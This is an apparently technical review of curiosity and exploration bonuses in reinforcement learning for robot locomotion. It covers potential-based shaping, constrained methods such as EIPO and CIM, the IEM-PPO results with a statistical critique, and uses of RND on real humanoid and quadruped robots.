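The paper's main example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there earns a reward of 21, and crawling to a nearby bush subtracts 5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best plant in the area, but 10% of the time the bush is better. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to future rewards, it should check the bush. It can stay there if the bush is better and otherwise return to the weed for good, so one trip can improve every later meal.

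Many standard algorithms underestimate the value of learning because they choose the policy that looks best given current knowledge, as if they would never learn anything more. They would score the caterpillar's trip to another bush as a plan to live on a bush that is probably worse. A bonus for informative experience can correct this mistake, and on this account it helps to the extent that it tracks information the agent can use. A bonus for learning every detail of how a robot's arms swing could distract it from walking, even if the bonus measured information perfectly.

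Lidayan and colleagues then apply potential-based shaping to the history instead of the physical state:

F = γφ(h_now) − φ(h_before)

They prove that a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form can guarantee this in every environment. This first theorem concerns systems that learn how to learn. In one test, such a system trained agents to choose between two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, with ten pulls each. Directly rewarding agents for pulling whichever machine had paid first made them stick with it too long. When the count of those pulls was used as a potential instead, training sped up and the system still found the best strategy.

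Their second theorem covers the ordinary case, in which an algorithm trains a single policy. The potential must have an upper limit and must never fall during training. The number of distinct states visited so far is an example. For an episode of N steps that begins at training step t, the return becomes

shaped return = task return − φ(h_t) + γᴺφ(h_{t+N})

Only the last term depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose the potential can't exceed 100 and has already reached 99.5. A policy can gain at most 0.5 more by raising it, so a policy that maximises the shaped return can be at most 0.5 below the best task return. A potential that rises but has an upper limit must eventually level off, so the possible error shrinks toward zero.

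The theorem doesn't determine when this happens. Tang and colleagues used 32-bit codes to count robot states, so a potential equal to the number of codes seen could in principle keep rising for 4.3 billion steps. Discounting makes the leftover term small at the start of a long episode, but the term matters more for decisions near the end.

The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length, which is false for Hopper and the other robots whose episodes end when they fall. Suppose the potential has levelled off at 100. With γ = 0.99, the added reward is then 99 − 100 = −1 on every step, which exactly cancels Hopper's reward for staying healthy. The robot could avoid this penalty by falling. Lidayan and colleagues handle early endings by adding all the remaining penalties at the final step. A Hopper that fell halfway through a 1,000-step episode would receive about −99 at once, discounted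 to the moment of the fall, so falling would not let it avoid the penalties.

### The Mountain Car test

Lidayan and colleagues tested their second theorem with PPO on Mountain Car. The car loses 1 point per step, and an episode ends after 200 steps or when the car reaches the goal. Height on either slope is a sign of progress, since the car has to climb the slope opposite the goal to build up speed. They used the car's distance from the bottom of the valley in three ways, with ten runs each.

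1. They paid the distance directly as a reward. The car went further up the slopes early in training, but it then learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the episode and stopped the payments.
2. They used the current distance as an ordinary potential. The car no longer avoided the goal, but it learned no faster than without the extra reward. One possible reason is that it lost reward every time it rolled back down, which it has to do to build up speed.
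3. They used a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached at any point in training. This potential rises when the car discovers how to get further and does not fall when it rolls back. PPO learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without the bonus, and kept doing so.

The comparison shows that the form of a bonus can matter more than the quantity it measures. It is weaker evidence about curiosity in general, because the designers already knew that the car had to increase its distance. An equivalent bonus for a HalfCheetah would reward its greatest distance along the track, which the dense task reward already nearly does.

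A second small experiment used a more general measure. An agent had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more of them than an agent without a bonus, then settled on the one that gave the reward. An agent given a bonus for varied lever-pulling kept switching between that lever and the others long after it had found the reward.

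Unmodified prediction error doesn't satisfy the theorem, because it goes down as well as up. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting an ICM-style bonus in two. The first part is an ordinary potential, equal to a frozen model's error on the current state, which makes unfamiliar states attractive without rewarding the agent for staying in them. The second is the best accuracy the forward model has achieved on a fixed set of test transitions, which can only rise and can't exceed 100%. Designers could replace the frozen model and the test set from time to time, but only between episodes. Random images would not keep raising the model's accuracy, so the noisy-TV problem would not arise. The researchers demonstrate this conversion numerically, but their PPO experiment uses only the simpler distance measure.

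They also object that PBIM removes all credit for information when the episode ends, because what an agent learns in one episode keeps its value in the next. If a Hopper discovers at step 300 how to recover from a stumble and falls at step 310, PBIM takes back the entire bonus for the discovery, even though the robot can use what it learned in every later episode.

This is a fair criticism of PBIM as a way to value exploration, but it doesn't affect the proof that PBIM preserves the best policies. PBIM also works with a raw RND or ICM bonus, which the rising-potential theorem doesn't cover. A rising potential preserves the credit for discoveries, but the designer has to find a useful quantity that never falls and soon levels off.

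### Limiting what the bonus may cost

Constrained methods leave the bonus as it is and adjust its influence according to the task return. Chen and colleagues begin with a finding about tasks that need little exploration: a curious agent can do worse there than one trained only on the task reward, because it goes on exploring when it could already be collecting reward. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), maximises the combined reward subject to a condition:

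task return of the curious policy = best achievable task return

If an algorithm could enforce this exactly, the bonus could only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task. Nobody knows the best achievable return, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a stand-in. The curious policy maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

which has the same effect as a bonus weight of 1/(1 + α). When the curious policy earns less task reward than the other one, α goes up and the bonus counts for less. When it earns more, α goes down.

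The robot can either walk, for a task reward of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.1, or flail, for a task reward of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.9. If the bonus starts at twice its normal size, flailing has the higher combined reward. The task-only policy learns to walk and earns 0.8 more task reward per step than the curious policy, so EIPO raises α. Once α exceeds 1, walking scores higher for the curious policy too.

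The same rule can stop exploration too soon. A policy trained with the bonus earns less task reward while its stride is half-learned than a task-only policy that shuffles, so EIPO reduces the bonus, perhaps before the stride has turned into a walk. The task-only policy is a good guide to the best achievable return only if it isn't stuck with a poor gait. This may be why the EIPO-based method in Sukhija and colleagues' tests lost its bonus too early.

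Training two policies would normally require two sets of experience. EIPO avoids this by having one policy learn from the other's experience. At first the curious policy acts and the task-only policy learns from the results, and the two swap roles whenever the current stage stops bringing improvement. Reusing experience this way relies on an approximation borrowed from PPO, which works only while the two policies behave similarly. Forbes and colleagues point out that EIPO has no proof that the best policies stay the same, and that it needs extra networks and computation.

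The practical results are still strong. Chen and colleagues tested EIPO, using RND as its bonus, against ordinary PPO and PPO plus RND on 61 Atari games. They report consistent gains, and EIPO matched the better baseline on both *Montezuma's Revenge*, where RND helps, and *James Bond*, where it hurts. In some games it beat both baselines. Automatic weighting can therefore save a designer from choosing a β for every task, but the trouble in Sukhija and colleagues' tests is more relevant to robots.

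### Constrained bonuses on sparse locomotion tasks

In *CIM*, Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022) propose constrained intrinsic motivation, which maximises the bonus on condition that the task return stays above a target. The target is always the agent's latest return multiplied by a factor somewhat above 1. If the factor were 1.1, an agent with a return of 0.5 would have a target of 0.55.

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, controls the balance. It grows while the task return is below the target and shrinks while the return is above it, and CIM divides the bonus by λ whenever λ is greater than 1. Before the robot has found any reward, both the return and the target are zero, so the bonus keeps its full strength. After the first success, the target rises above the return, λ grows, and the bonus fades. This works like a schedule that lowers β over time, except that it starts when the robot first succeeds.

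CIM guarantees less than EIPO's ideal condition would, because its target depends on the robot's latest performance rather than the best possible performance. If the robot improves by less than the factor each time, CIM reduces the bonus, whether the robot is close to a perfect gait or stuck in a bad one.

How the method measures novelty may matter just as much. The bonus rewards states far from others the robot has recently visited, but it measures distance using only a few quantities the designer selects. For HalfCheetah and Ant, these are the torso's forward position and forward speed, and the bonus applies only when both are positive. The robot therefore gets no bonus for moving its legs in new ways while staying in place. The method also requires the robot to sense its position along the track, which the standard robots can't do.

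CIM is one of the few constrained methods whose main experiments include simulated robots. The researchers trained PPO on three tasks with a single reward at the end. HalfCheetah had to run 20 metres, Ant had to travel 10 metres forward, and a humanoid lying on the ground had to raise its torso above a set height, each within 500 steps. They compared CIM with methods including ICM, RND and APT, which explores without any task reward before training on the task. PPO without a bonus failed on all three tasks, and CIM was the only method to solve them all consistently in five runs per setting.

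These results don't separate the effects of the two parts, because CIM's bonus already included the information that moving forward matters, while the standard versions of the others did not. Two further tests are more useful. When the researchers removed the Lagrange multiplier from CIM and simply added the bonus, the robots did worse, so the automatic weighting helped. When they added both parts to the competing bonuses, all improved to some degree, most clearly on HalfCheetah. Adding the multiplier to one of them, MADE, raised its performance by nearly half over what it achieved with the designer's information alone. On Ant, however, ICM did not improve with either part, and adjusting the weight can't help if a bonus never gets the robot to the reward.

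The evidence on weighting is therefore encouraging for locomotion tasks with sparse rewards. It doesn't apply directly to tasks with dense rewards, where the task return is above zero almost from the start. In those tasks, CIM's target would begin to rise immediately, and the bonus could fade before the robot had explored much.

### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

EIPO's two policies suggest a more complete separation. One policy can explore, training on the bonus or on the combined reward, while a second trains on the task reward alone, using the experience both have collected. The designer then deploys only the second. Its reward never includes the bonus, so its objective is the original one at any β, without potentials or repayments. The exploring policy can move erratically throughout training, provided that the task policy learns something from the data.

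The weak point is that the task policy has to learn from movements another policy chose. SAC is suited to this because it learns from stored transitions, but PPO needs data from a policy close to the one it is updating, which is why EIPO has to keep its two policies similar. Even SAC can go wrong when the data cover too little. If the explorer has produced thousands of falls but only a few steps of steady running, the task policy's value estimates for running will be unreliable. It may then choose untested movements because it overestimates their value, or ignore the gait the explorer found because it underestimates it. Letting the task policy act part of the time would correct such mistakes, but would leave fewer steps for the explorer. If a budget of 10 million steps were split evenly, the explorer would have 5 million and would have to explore well enough to make up for the other half.

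Exploring first and learning the task afterwards is a simpler version of the same idea. It gives the final policy the right objective but requires choosing when to stop exploring. APT works this way, and in the CIM experiments it solved two small control tasks but failed on all three robots. The explore-first methods in Sukhija and colleagues' comparison did better, though with a hand-tuned first phase. One likely difference is the size of the space to explore. An agent can cover a pendulum's states thoroughly in a short time, but a humanoid with hundreds of sensor readings can keep reaching new positions on the floor, most of which are of little use to a policy that later has to stand up.

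## Whether bonuses help when the task reward is dense

The standard locomotion tasks reward the robot at almost every step, so gains on sparse-reward tasks do not settle the main practical question of whether bonuses help when the reward is dense. Burda and colleagues expected a bonus to be of little general use in that case. Zhang and colleagues argued that it can still help, because PPO's random noise can leave a robot in a local optimum even when it gets constant feedback. They tested two bonuses on four of the standard robots.

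### Three versions of PPO

One version, called ICM-PPO, adds a curiosity bonus to the task reward. A network with one hidden layer of 32 units predicts the next sensor readings, and the bonus is the squared error of that prediction. Despite its name, ICM-PPO has no encoder or inverse model.

The other version, IEM-PPO, is their own proposal (IEM stands for intrinsic exploration module). They train a network to estimate how many steps apart two states from the robot's experience are. They then compute the bonus from the network's estimate for two consecutive states, which are always one step apart. An estimate of 3 means that the robot made a change in one step that the network predicts would take three. The robot gets a larger bonus for large, abrupt changes, whereas a prediction-error bonus rewards changes that the model predicted badly.

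Zhang and colleagues present this as a substitute for counting visits because they expect the bonus to shrink as the robot explores, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. A perfect network would output 1 for every pair of consecutive states, which leaves a constant bonus. A regular gait could keep the bonus higher than that. Suppose a stride repeats every 10 steps and the network trains equally often on gaps of 1 to 20 steps. The network then can't distinguish states 1 step apart from states 11 steps apart, so its best estimate for both is 6. The bonus may therefore reward brisk or rhythmic movement as well as novelty, which could help a running robot for reasons unrelated to curiosity.

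The table gives the average task return over the last 100 episodes, from three runs per method. The number after each ± is the spread that Zhang and colleagues report, and the percentages compare each bonus with plain PPO.

| Task | Training steps | PPO | ICM-PPO | IEM-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 million | 4,824 ± 545 | 4,834 ± 571 (+0.2%) | 5,074 ± 360 (+5.2%) |
| Swimmer | 1 million | 242 ± 5 | 324 ± 3 (+34%) | 368 ± 2 (+52%) |
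| Hopper | 1 million | 2,060 ± 883 | 2,018 ± 828 (−2.0%) | 2,159 ± 770 (+4.8%) |
| Walker2d | 4 million | 2,761 ± 1,203 | 2,801 ± 1,214 (+1.5%) | 2,971 ± 1,108 (+7.6%) |

The prediction-error bonus made almost no difference except on Swimmer. IEM-PPO had the highest average on all four tasks, but its lead was modest on three of them.

### What three runs can show

The figures in the table that Zhang and colleagues label "variance" are probably standard deviations. A variance of 883 on Hopper would mean a standard deviation of about 30 points, which seems far too small. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 673 across five runs of SAC on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues also do not specify whether they measured the spread between runs or between episodes.

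If they are also deviations between runs, most of the differences are well within the range of chance. On HalfCheetah, the standard error of the gap between IEM-PPO and PPO is

√((545² + 360²) / 3) ≈ 377

while the gap itself is 250. On Walker2d the gap is less than a quarter of its standard error, and on Hopper about a seventh. Swimmer is the exception. Prediction error gained 82 points there with a standard error of about 3, so luck between runs is a poor explanation.

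Three runs per method would be weak evidence even if every IEM run beat every PPO run. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so this would happen in one experiment in 20, on average, even if the bonus did nothing. An 80% chance of detecting gains as small as those in the table, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 54 runs per method on HalfCheetah, 470 on Walker2d and 1,100 on Hopper.

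The consistency of the IEM results makes them more credible. IEM-PPO was ahead on all four tasks and at three other noise settings on HalfCheetah. If the bonus made no difference, it would lead in all seven comparisons about once in 128 tries. A small real benefit is plausible, although Zhang and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also designed IEM-PPO. Prediction error had no such consistent lead. In a separate test with five runs, it was about 80 points ahead of PPO on HalfCheetah instead of 10, which shows roughly how much these small gaps can vary.

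### Tuning the noise instead

The PPO baseline was reasonably strong. Zhang and colleagues normalised the advantages, stopped updates that changed the policy too much, and report better results than the original PPO paper. On HalfCheetah they also used the best noise width they found for plain PPO, and they kept the other settings unchanged when they added a bonus. That choice favours PPO and makes the IEM gains more credible. However, they don't report the bonus weights or how they chose them, so the prediction-error bonus may have done little because its weight was too low.

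The noise mattered more than either bonus on HalfCheetah. With a fixed noise width σ, PPO levelled off at a return of about 4,000. When σ shrank as the return rose, PPO reached about 5,000 with the best starting value of σ. This improvement of roughly 25% required no curiosity bonus and was about five times the gain from IEM. A researcher who tuned a bonus but left σ at a poor value could easily credit curiosity with an improvement that better noise would also have produced.

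Other work on PPO suggests the same. According to *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), a large 2021 study by Andrychowicz and colleagues tried many ways of regularising the policy on five MuJoCo tasks. Most performed about equally well, although entropy constraints helped on HalfCheetah. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested that careful initialisation already gives PPO useful exploration. Their study concerned the randomness of actions, not curiosity, but it suggests that a bonus has less to improve when the baseline is well configured.

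Zhang and colleagues also claim that IEM makes PPO more stable, in the sense of tolerating different noise settings. They tested this on HalfCheetah with three runs per setting:

| Starting σ | PPO | IEM-PPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4,824 | 5,074 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 4,268 | 5,252 | 23.1% |
| 0.4 | 4,243 | 5,034 | 18.7% |
| 0.2 | 4,084 | 4,296 | 5.2% |

The claim holds for σ between 0.4 and 0.6, where IEM-PPO's average return varies by 218 points and PPO's by 582. Over the whole table, however, IEM-PPO's return varies more, by 956 points compared with 740 for PPO. The benefit of IEM-PPO is 23% when both methods use σ = 0.5, but 8.9% when each uses its best setting.

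There is also no good evidence that IEM reduces the spread between runs. PPO's standard deviation on HalfCheetah is about 1.5 times IEM-PPO's, but with only three runs each, one standard deviation would have to be more than six times the other for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test.

The efficiency claim is also hard to quantify. Zhang and colleagues show learning curves but do not report how many steps each method needed to reach a given return. In their first HalfCheetah comparison, the prediction-error bonus had little effect early in training and helped slightly later, whereas a bonus that mainly helped the robot find a gait would probably help early. They report training time only in a chart for Swimmer, where both bonuses slowed training. IEM-PPO may therefore need fewer steps but still take longer to train.

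### Why Swimmer is different

The gains on Swimmer are too large to dismiss, but the bonus may help more by offsetting a poor discount factor than by improving exploration. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.99, and a badly tuned discount factor has hurt standard algorithms on this task before. A bonus for changing posture could compensate if the policy gives too little weight to the later benefit of a stroke.

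A simple policy can swim well. Malomgré and Simoens's expert on Swimmer was an open-loop controller, which moves the joints without using the sensors. It scored about 360, close to IEM-PPO's 368, while SAC on its own averaged 101. A simple check would be to run plain PPO with several higher values of γ. If it also reached 360, the Swimmer result would be evidence of a badly set baseline rather than a need for curiosity.

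### A constant reward as a control

Part of the benefit on Hopper and Walker2d could come from a reward for staying upright. Zheng and colleagues controlled for this in their 2018 experiments with PPO by giving some agents a constant bonus at every step, with no information about novelty. They tried four bonus sizes, from 0.001 to 1, and kept the best one for each task.

Zheng and colleagues report that the constant bonus helped on Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, but not on Ant and Humanoid, where episodes can also end early. They withheld the task reward and gave the accumulated amount every 20 steps, so it was not an ordinary dense reward. Their results still show that a bonus unrelated to curiosity can produce some of the improvement on robots that can fall.

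IEM's bonus may include such a constant, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a constant bonus. Its gains of 5% on Hopper and 8% on Walker2d could therefore come from rewarding survival, if they are real. The gains on HalfCheetah and Swimmer need another explanation, because episodes in those tasks have a fixed length.

Zheng and colleagues mainly tested a bonus that the agent learns from the task reward. After each policy update, their algorithm estimates how a small change in the bonus would have affected the task return, then adjusts the bonus in the direction that would have raised it. Over ten runs per task, agents with the learned bonus did better than plain PPO on four of five tasks and worse on the fifth, Ant. On three tasks, agents trained on the learned bonus alone did about as well as those that also received the task reward. An added reward can evidently help a robot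 learn to move, but this bonus contains information about what the task requires, which a measure of novelty does not.

### Exploring where the value estimates are wrong

Exploration can use the task reward without adding anything to it. In *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control*, Saglam and Kozat (2022) direct the robot toward actions whose value it estimates badly. The error they use is the temporal-difference error:

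δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose the agent values an action at 100. It takes the action, receives a reward of 2 and reaches a state where it values its next action at 101. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new estimate is 2 + 0.99 × 101 = 101.99, so the error is 1.99.

A second network, the explorer, learns to make this error large. With algorithms such as SAC, it adds a push to the policy's action:

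action taken = policy's action + λ × explorer's output

With PPO, the explorer's output instead becomes an extra input to the policy and value networks. In both cases the task reward stays the same, and Saglam and Kozat switch the explorer off when they measure performance. The explorer soon stops favoring a strange arm movement that has no effect on future reward, whereas a prediction-error bonus might keep rewarding that movement. The explorer could still favor actions with random rewards or outcomes, since these keep the value error high.

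Saglam and Kozat tested the method with five algorithms, using ten runs of one million steps. They report that it matched or beat random exploration in nearly every case, with particularly large gains on Ant and Humanoid. The gain on HalfCheetah was slight when the algorithm learned from stored transitions. They think careful exploration matters less on HalfCheetah because its episodes have a fixed length.

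The paper's test of different λ values is more revealing. It used PPO and TD3. Like SAC, TD3 learns from stored transitions. The paper describes λ = 0 as always taking the action the policy prefers.

| Algorithm | λ | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Hopper | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 3,179 | 700 | 3,126 | 128 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 5,225 | 1,010 | 3,436 | 134 |
| PPO | 0.3 | 2,500 | 635 | 1,890 | 123 |
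| TD3 | 0 | 8,854 | 3,042 | 4,994 | 105 |
| TD3 | 0.1 | 8,763 | 2,704 | 5,080 | 108 |
| TD3 | 0.3 | 9,939 | 3,350 | 4,942 | 134 |
| TD3 | 1.0 | 2,733 | 253 | 203 | 26 |

With no added exploration, TD3 already got 89% of its best HalfCheetah return and 98% of its best Hopper return. The dense reward evidently accounted for most of the performance. The explorer could still increase returns, including by 27% on Swimmer, but it needed careful tuning. The λ that worked best overall for TD3 made PPO perform worse on all four tasks than it did without the explorer. Saglam and Kozat used the best λ for each type of algorithm in their main comparison, which included the tasks in this table, so the results may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

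Saglam and Kozat's experiments are stronger evidence that directed exploration helps on dense-reward tasks than those of Zhang and colleagues, partly because they include more runs. They do not show that a curiosity bonus would also help, because Saglam and Kozat did not test ICM or RND and their own method never changes the reward.

### ICM and RND with SAC

Malomgré and Simoens tested ICM and RND on dense locomotion rewards by adding each bonus to SAC, with a weight chosen to make the bonus about 1% of the task reward. They report that the bonuses could hinder learning and that runs with ICM on HalfCheetah were highly unstable. They give only learning curves for this test, so it is uncertain how much the bonuses reduced performance.

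The noticeable harm from such a small bonus is surprising, because a non-negative bonus that stayed at 1% of the task return could reduce the best policy's task return by only about 1%. A larger loss must come from the learning process or from a bonus that did not stay that small. For example, a HalfCheetah earns almost no task reward early in training, so a bonus scaled to a good runner's reward could be a large part of its total reward. The bonuses that SAC stores may also have become outdated.

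The same study gives a reason not to blame dense rewards alone. Malomgré and Simoens also built sparse versions of three tasks, in which the robot is rewarded only for reaching checkpoints and cannot sense its position. The average returns were:

| Training reward | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 23.5 | 89.3 | 4.3 |
| Task reward and RND | 14.2 | 52.8 | −0.2 |
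| Task reward and ICM | −0.2 | 56.6 | −0.1 |

Neither bonus helped even when the task reward was sparse, where curiosity should help most and where earlier experiments had found clear gains. The bonus weight may have been wrong for these tasks, or the bonuses may not have suited SAC as implemented. Either problem could also explain the results with dense rewards. Sukhija and colleagues, after all, got good results from SAC with an RND-style bonus when an algorithm adjusted the bonus weight during training.

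Better exploration could still help on most of the dense tasks. Malomgré and Simoens mainly studied a bonus for resembling an expert, which they computed from a few incomplete demonstrations. Over five runs, it raised SAC's average return from 2,946 to 3,643 on Hopper and from 3,604 to 5,282 on Ant. On Ant it also cut the standard deviation between runs from 1,704 to 222, which would be consistent with some of the ordinary runs having been stuck in poor gaits. Some of these agents also practised from the expert's states beforehand, so the bonus may not account for all of the improvement. On HalfCheetah, where SAC already learned well from forward speed, the average return fell from 11,217 to 9,867 even though the bonus used information from an expert.

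### Dense rewards that lead nowhere

What a reward encourages may matter more than whether it is dense. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tests this in a grid world where the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. The researchers varied the reward while keeping the task the same, then added E3B, a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. The table gives the success rates for one of their agents, RetNet, a network with memory, averaged over ten runs.

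| Task reward | Without bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only for success | 16% | 56% |
| Frequent reward for progress along the path | 75% | 61% |
| Frequent reward for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% |
| Reward for success, small penalty for each wrong step | 0% | 55% |

When the dense reward led toward the goal, four of the five memory networks did worse with E3B than without it. When an equally frequent reward did not lead toward the goal, E3B helped as much as it did under a sparse reward. That reward was a penalty for leaving the path. It did not change the best policy, since a perfect agent never leaves the path, but it taught every agent to stay on squares it knew to be safe. Another bonus, NovelD, also got agents to move beyond those squares, even though it was only 0.3 times as large as the penalty. NovelD was also less disruptive than E3B when the dense reward led toward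 the goal, and it raised one network's success rate from 67% to 82%.

The result comes from discrete grid worlds where memory is essential, so it may not apply to walking. But it suggests that a bonus might help on Ant and be useless or harmful on HalfCheetah, although both rewards are dense. HalfCheetah's reward rises with every small increase in speed, so a bonus has little to correct. Ant is closer to the case with the penalty, because its control cost favours standing still, and Sukhija and colleagues' bonus helped under a similar cost. Chen and colleagues' finding that curiosity can hurt on tasks that need little exploration is also consistent with this.

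### An experiment that could settle the matter

A better test would train both PPO and SAC on all six standard robots, with five versions of the training reward:

| Training reward | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | the baseline |
| Task reward plus a constant | measures the effect of rewarding survival |
| Task reward plus the error of an untrained model | measures the effect of any arbitrary push |
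| Task reward plus the error of a trained model | tests ordinary curiosity |
| Task reward plus information gain, with an automatic weight | tests a stronger modern method |

The constant should match the average size of the curiosity bonus.

Every version would need the same amount of tuning, such as 20 combinations of settings with three runs each. The baseline search should include the noise width and the discount factor, because tuning these is most likely to produce gains that could be mistaken for a benefit from curiosity. The final comparison must then use new runs, because the best tuning score may be partly luck. On HalfCheetah, even if all 20 combinations were equally good, the luckiest would appear about 500 points better than average, twice the gain that Zhang and colleagues report for IEM.

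If the spread in Zhang and colleagues' results is typical, fifty new runs per version would be enough to detect a difference of about 5% on HalfCheetah, but only about 23% on Hopper and Walker2d. Detecting smaller effects on those two tasks would take hundreds of runs, and a designer probably should not care about a 5% gain when repeated runs of the same algorithm differ by 40%.

The experiment requires 3,600 tuning runs and 3,000 final runs. Sukhija and colleagues' measurements with their faster software library suggest that a million steps takes roughly an hour on one graphics card. At one million steps per run, the experiment would take about nine months on one card, or nine days on 30. The results should include the task return without any bonus, the number of steps needed to reach a preset return, and the computing time.

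## What curiosity bonuses have done on legged robots

EVAL-03 is a humanoid robot about 24 centimetres tall that Sony developed for research on entertainment robots. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs*, Katayama, Koda and colleagues (2025) used PPO in simulation to train a policy that moves its legs to follow speed commands over slopes, stairs and rough ground. Without a curiosity bonus, the policy tended to shuffle, lifting the feet as little as possible to avoid a fall, even though the task reward already included a term for foot clearance.

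The weights in the task reward may explain why. The clearance term adds 0.2 on each time step when the swinging foot is at the right height, and a fall subtracts 200. One fall therefore cancels 1,000 time steps of clearance reward, or ten seconds of walking at the policy's rate of 100 decisions per second. Until the robot can swing its legs without falling, it gets more reward by shuffling.

Katayama and colleagues added an RND bonus with a weight of 2.0, computed only from the positions of the two feet relative to the body and a height scan of the surrounding ground. The robot gets a larger bonus for putting its feet where it has seldom put them on that kind of terrain. The scan supplies 117 of the bonus's 123 inputs, so some of the bonus may come from unfamiliar terrain regardless of how the robot moves its feet.

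Here the bonus moved the behaviour towards the intended objective, and there are two possible explanations. Shuffling may have been a local optimum, and the bonus helped the robot find a gait with a higher task return. Or shuffling may have been the best gait under the task reward, and the bonus changed the objective in a direction the designers wanted. Comparing the task return with and without the bonus would distinguish between them, but Katayama and colleagues describe the difference in foot clearance without measuring it.

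On the real robot, the final policy descended steps of 10 and 20 millimetres in every trial and a 25-millimetre step in 60% of trials. It could not climb even a 5-millimetre step. The hardware comparison varied the robot's motion sensors, not the bonus, so it doesn't show how much the bonus helped.

### Choosing what counts as new

Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of computing RND from chosen quantities, which they call the curiosity state, in *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*. Their robot has four legs with wheels, and it balances on its back wheels while using its front legs as arms. In the main task, it receives a reward of 1 on every step when a door's hinge angle is between 1.5 and 2.1 radians (roughly 86 to 120 degrees). Other terms reward an upright posture and smooth movement, but nothing in the task reward guides the robot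 to the door.

The curiosity state consists of the angles and speeds of the door hinge and handle, plus the distance from the robot to the handle. The researchers clipped the distance at 2 metres because otherwise the robot could have earned a bonus by wandering off to new places. The simulator supplies the handle angle during training and the finished policy doesn't need it, so a designer can base the bonus on quantities that the real robot cannot sense.

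Schwarke and colleagues compared several training rewards with ten runs each. They counted a run as successful if the final policy completed the task more than 25% of the time.

| Training reward | Push door | Pull door | Move a package to a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, no bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RND on all observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense task reward | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity state, weight 100 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
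| Curiosity state, weight 200 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Curiosity state, weight 300 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Without a bonus, the robot learned to stand still, but with one it typically learned to stand, then played with the handle, opened the door slightly and finally found the task reward. The results are strong evidence that the bonus helps on push doors and packages. The evidence is weaker on pull doors, where a difference of three runs to none would arise by chance about one time in ten.

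The failure of ordinary RND is harder to interpret because the robot's observations did not include the handle angle. The two versions of RND therefore differed in both the information they received and the number of inputs. A test that added the handle angle to the full observations would show whether reducing the number of inputs mattered on its own.

Choosing the inputs to the bonus builds in some knowledge of the task, but less than a shaped reward does. A bonus based on the handle's movement directs the learner to the relevant object without specifying how to grasp it or which way to turn it. The choice of inputs also limits which new behaviors earn a bonus. EVAL-03 receives none for a new way of moving its torso unless that also changes where its feet go. This limit can keep irrelevant or noisy sensors from distracting the robot, but it can also leave out a movement the task requires.

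The scale of the bonus also depends on these choices. Schwarke and colleagues used weights 50 to 150 times as large as the one on EVAL-03, but their networks were much smaller and took different inputs, so the weights are not comparable. They found that dividing the bonus by its running standard deviation, as Burda and colleagues had done, kept it from shrinking to nearly zero, and they normalised the inputs instead.

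On the real robot, the trained policies opened a push door more than 15 times and moved a package more than 5 times without failing. Fifteen successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%.

RND with selectable inputs is now part of standard software for training legged robots. In *RSL-RL*, Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source library from ETH Zürich and NVIDIA that includes it as an option for sparse rewards. They argue that curiosity can greatly reduce the need for hand-designed dense rewards, and give the door experiment as an example. Including RND in the library makes a bonus easy to try, but doesn't show how often people use it or whether it helps ordinary walking.

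### Human-like gaits and rough terrain

On tasks that already have dense rewards, the measured effects are smaller. In *Think on your feet*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained N1, a 23-kilogram humanoid from Noetix Robotics, to follow changing speed commands. The reward included terms for speed and smooth movement, and a style reward for resembling recorded human motion. They added a hashed-count bonus and reported a higher average return in simulation.

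They also measured how far the robot's joint movements were from human recordings. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Movement | Without bonus | With bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1,402.5 | 1,404.1 | +0.1% |
| Jogging | 1,640.3 | 1,637.1 | −0.2% |
| Walking backwards | 756.7 | 742.5 | −1.9% |
| Turning | 1,080.1 | 1,054.8 | −2.3% |

Huang and colleagues say that the training recordings contained only straight walking and running. The improvements therefore came on movements the robot had to work out for itself, where exploration should help most. The differences on those two movements are larger than the spread across 20 parallel trials, although such trials don't measure how much results would vary between separate training runs. The robot also walked, ran and stopped in the real world using the complete method.

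Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combined more bonuses in *Entropy-Controlled Intrinsic Motivation Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Robot Locomotion in Complex Terrains*, but tested them only in simulation. They used ANYmal C, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, on six terrains including stairs and stepping stones. They added ICM, RND and a count-based bonus to the task reward, penalised abrupt actions, and adjusted the weight on the policy's randomness during training. Across the terrains, the complete method's return was 8.6% higher than PPO's.

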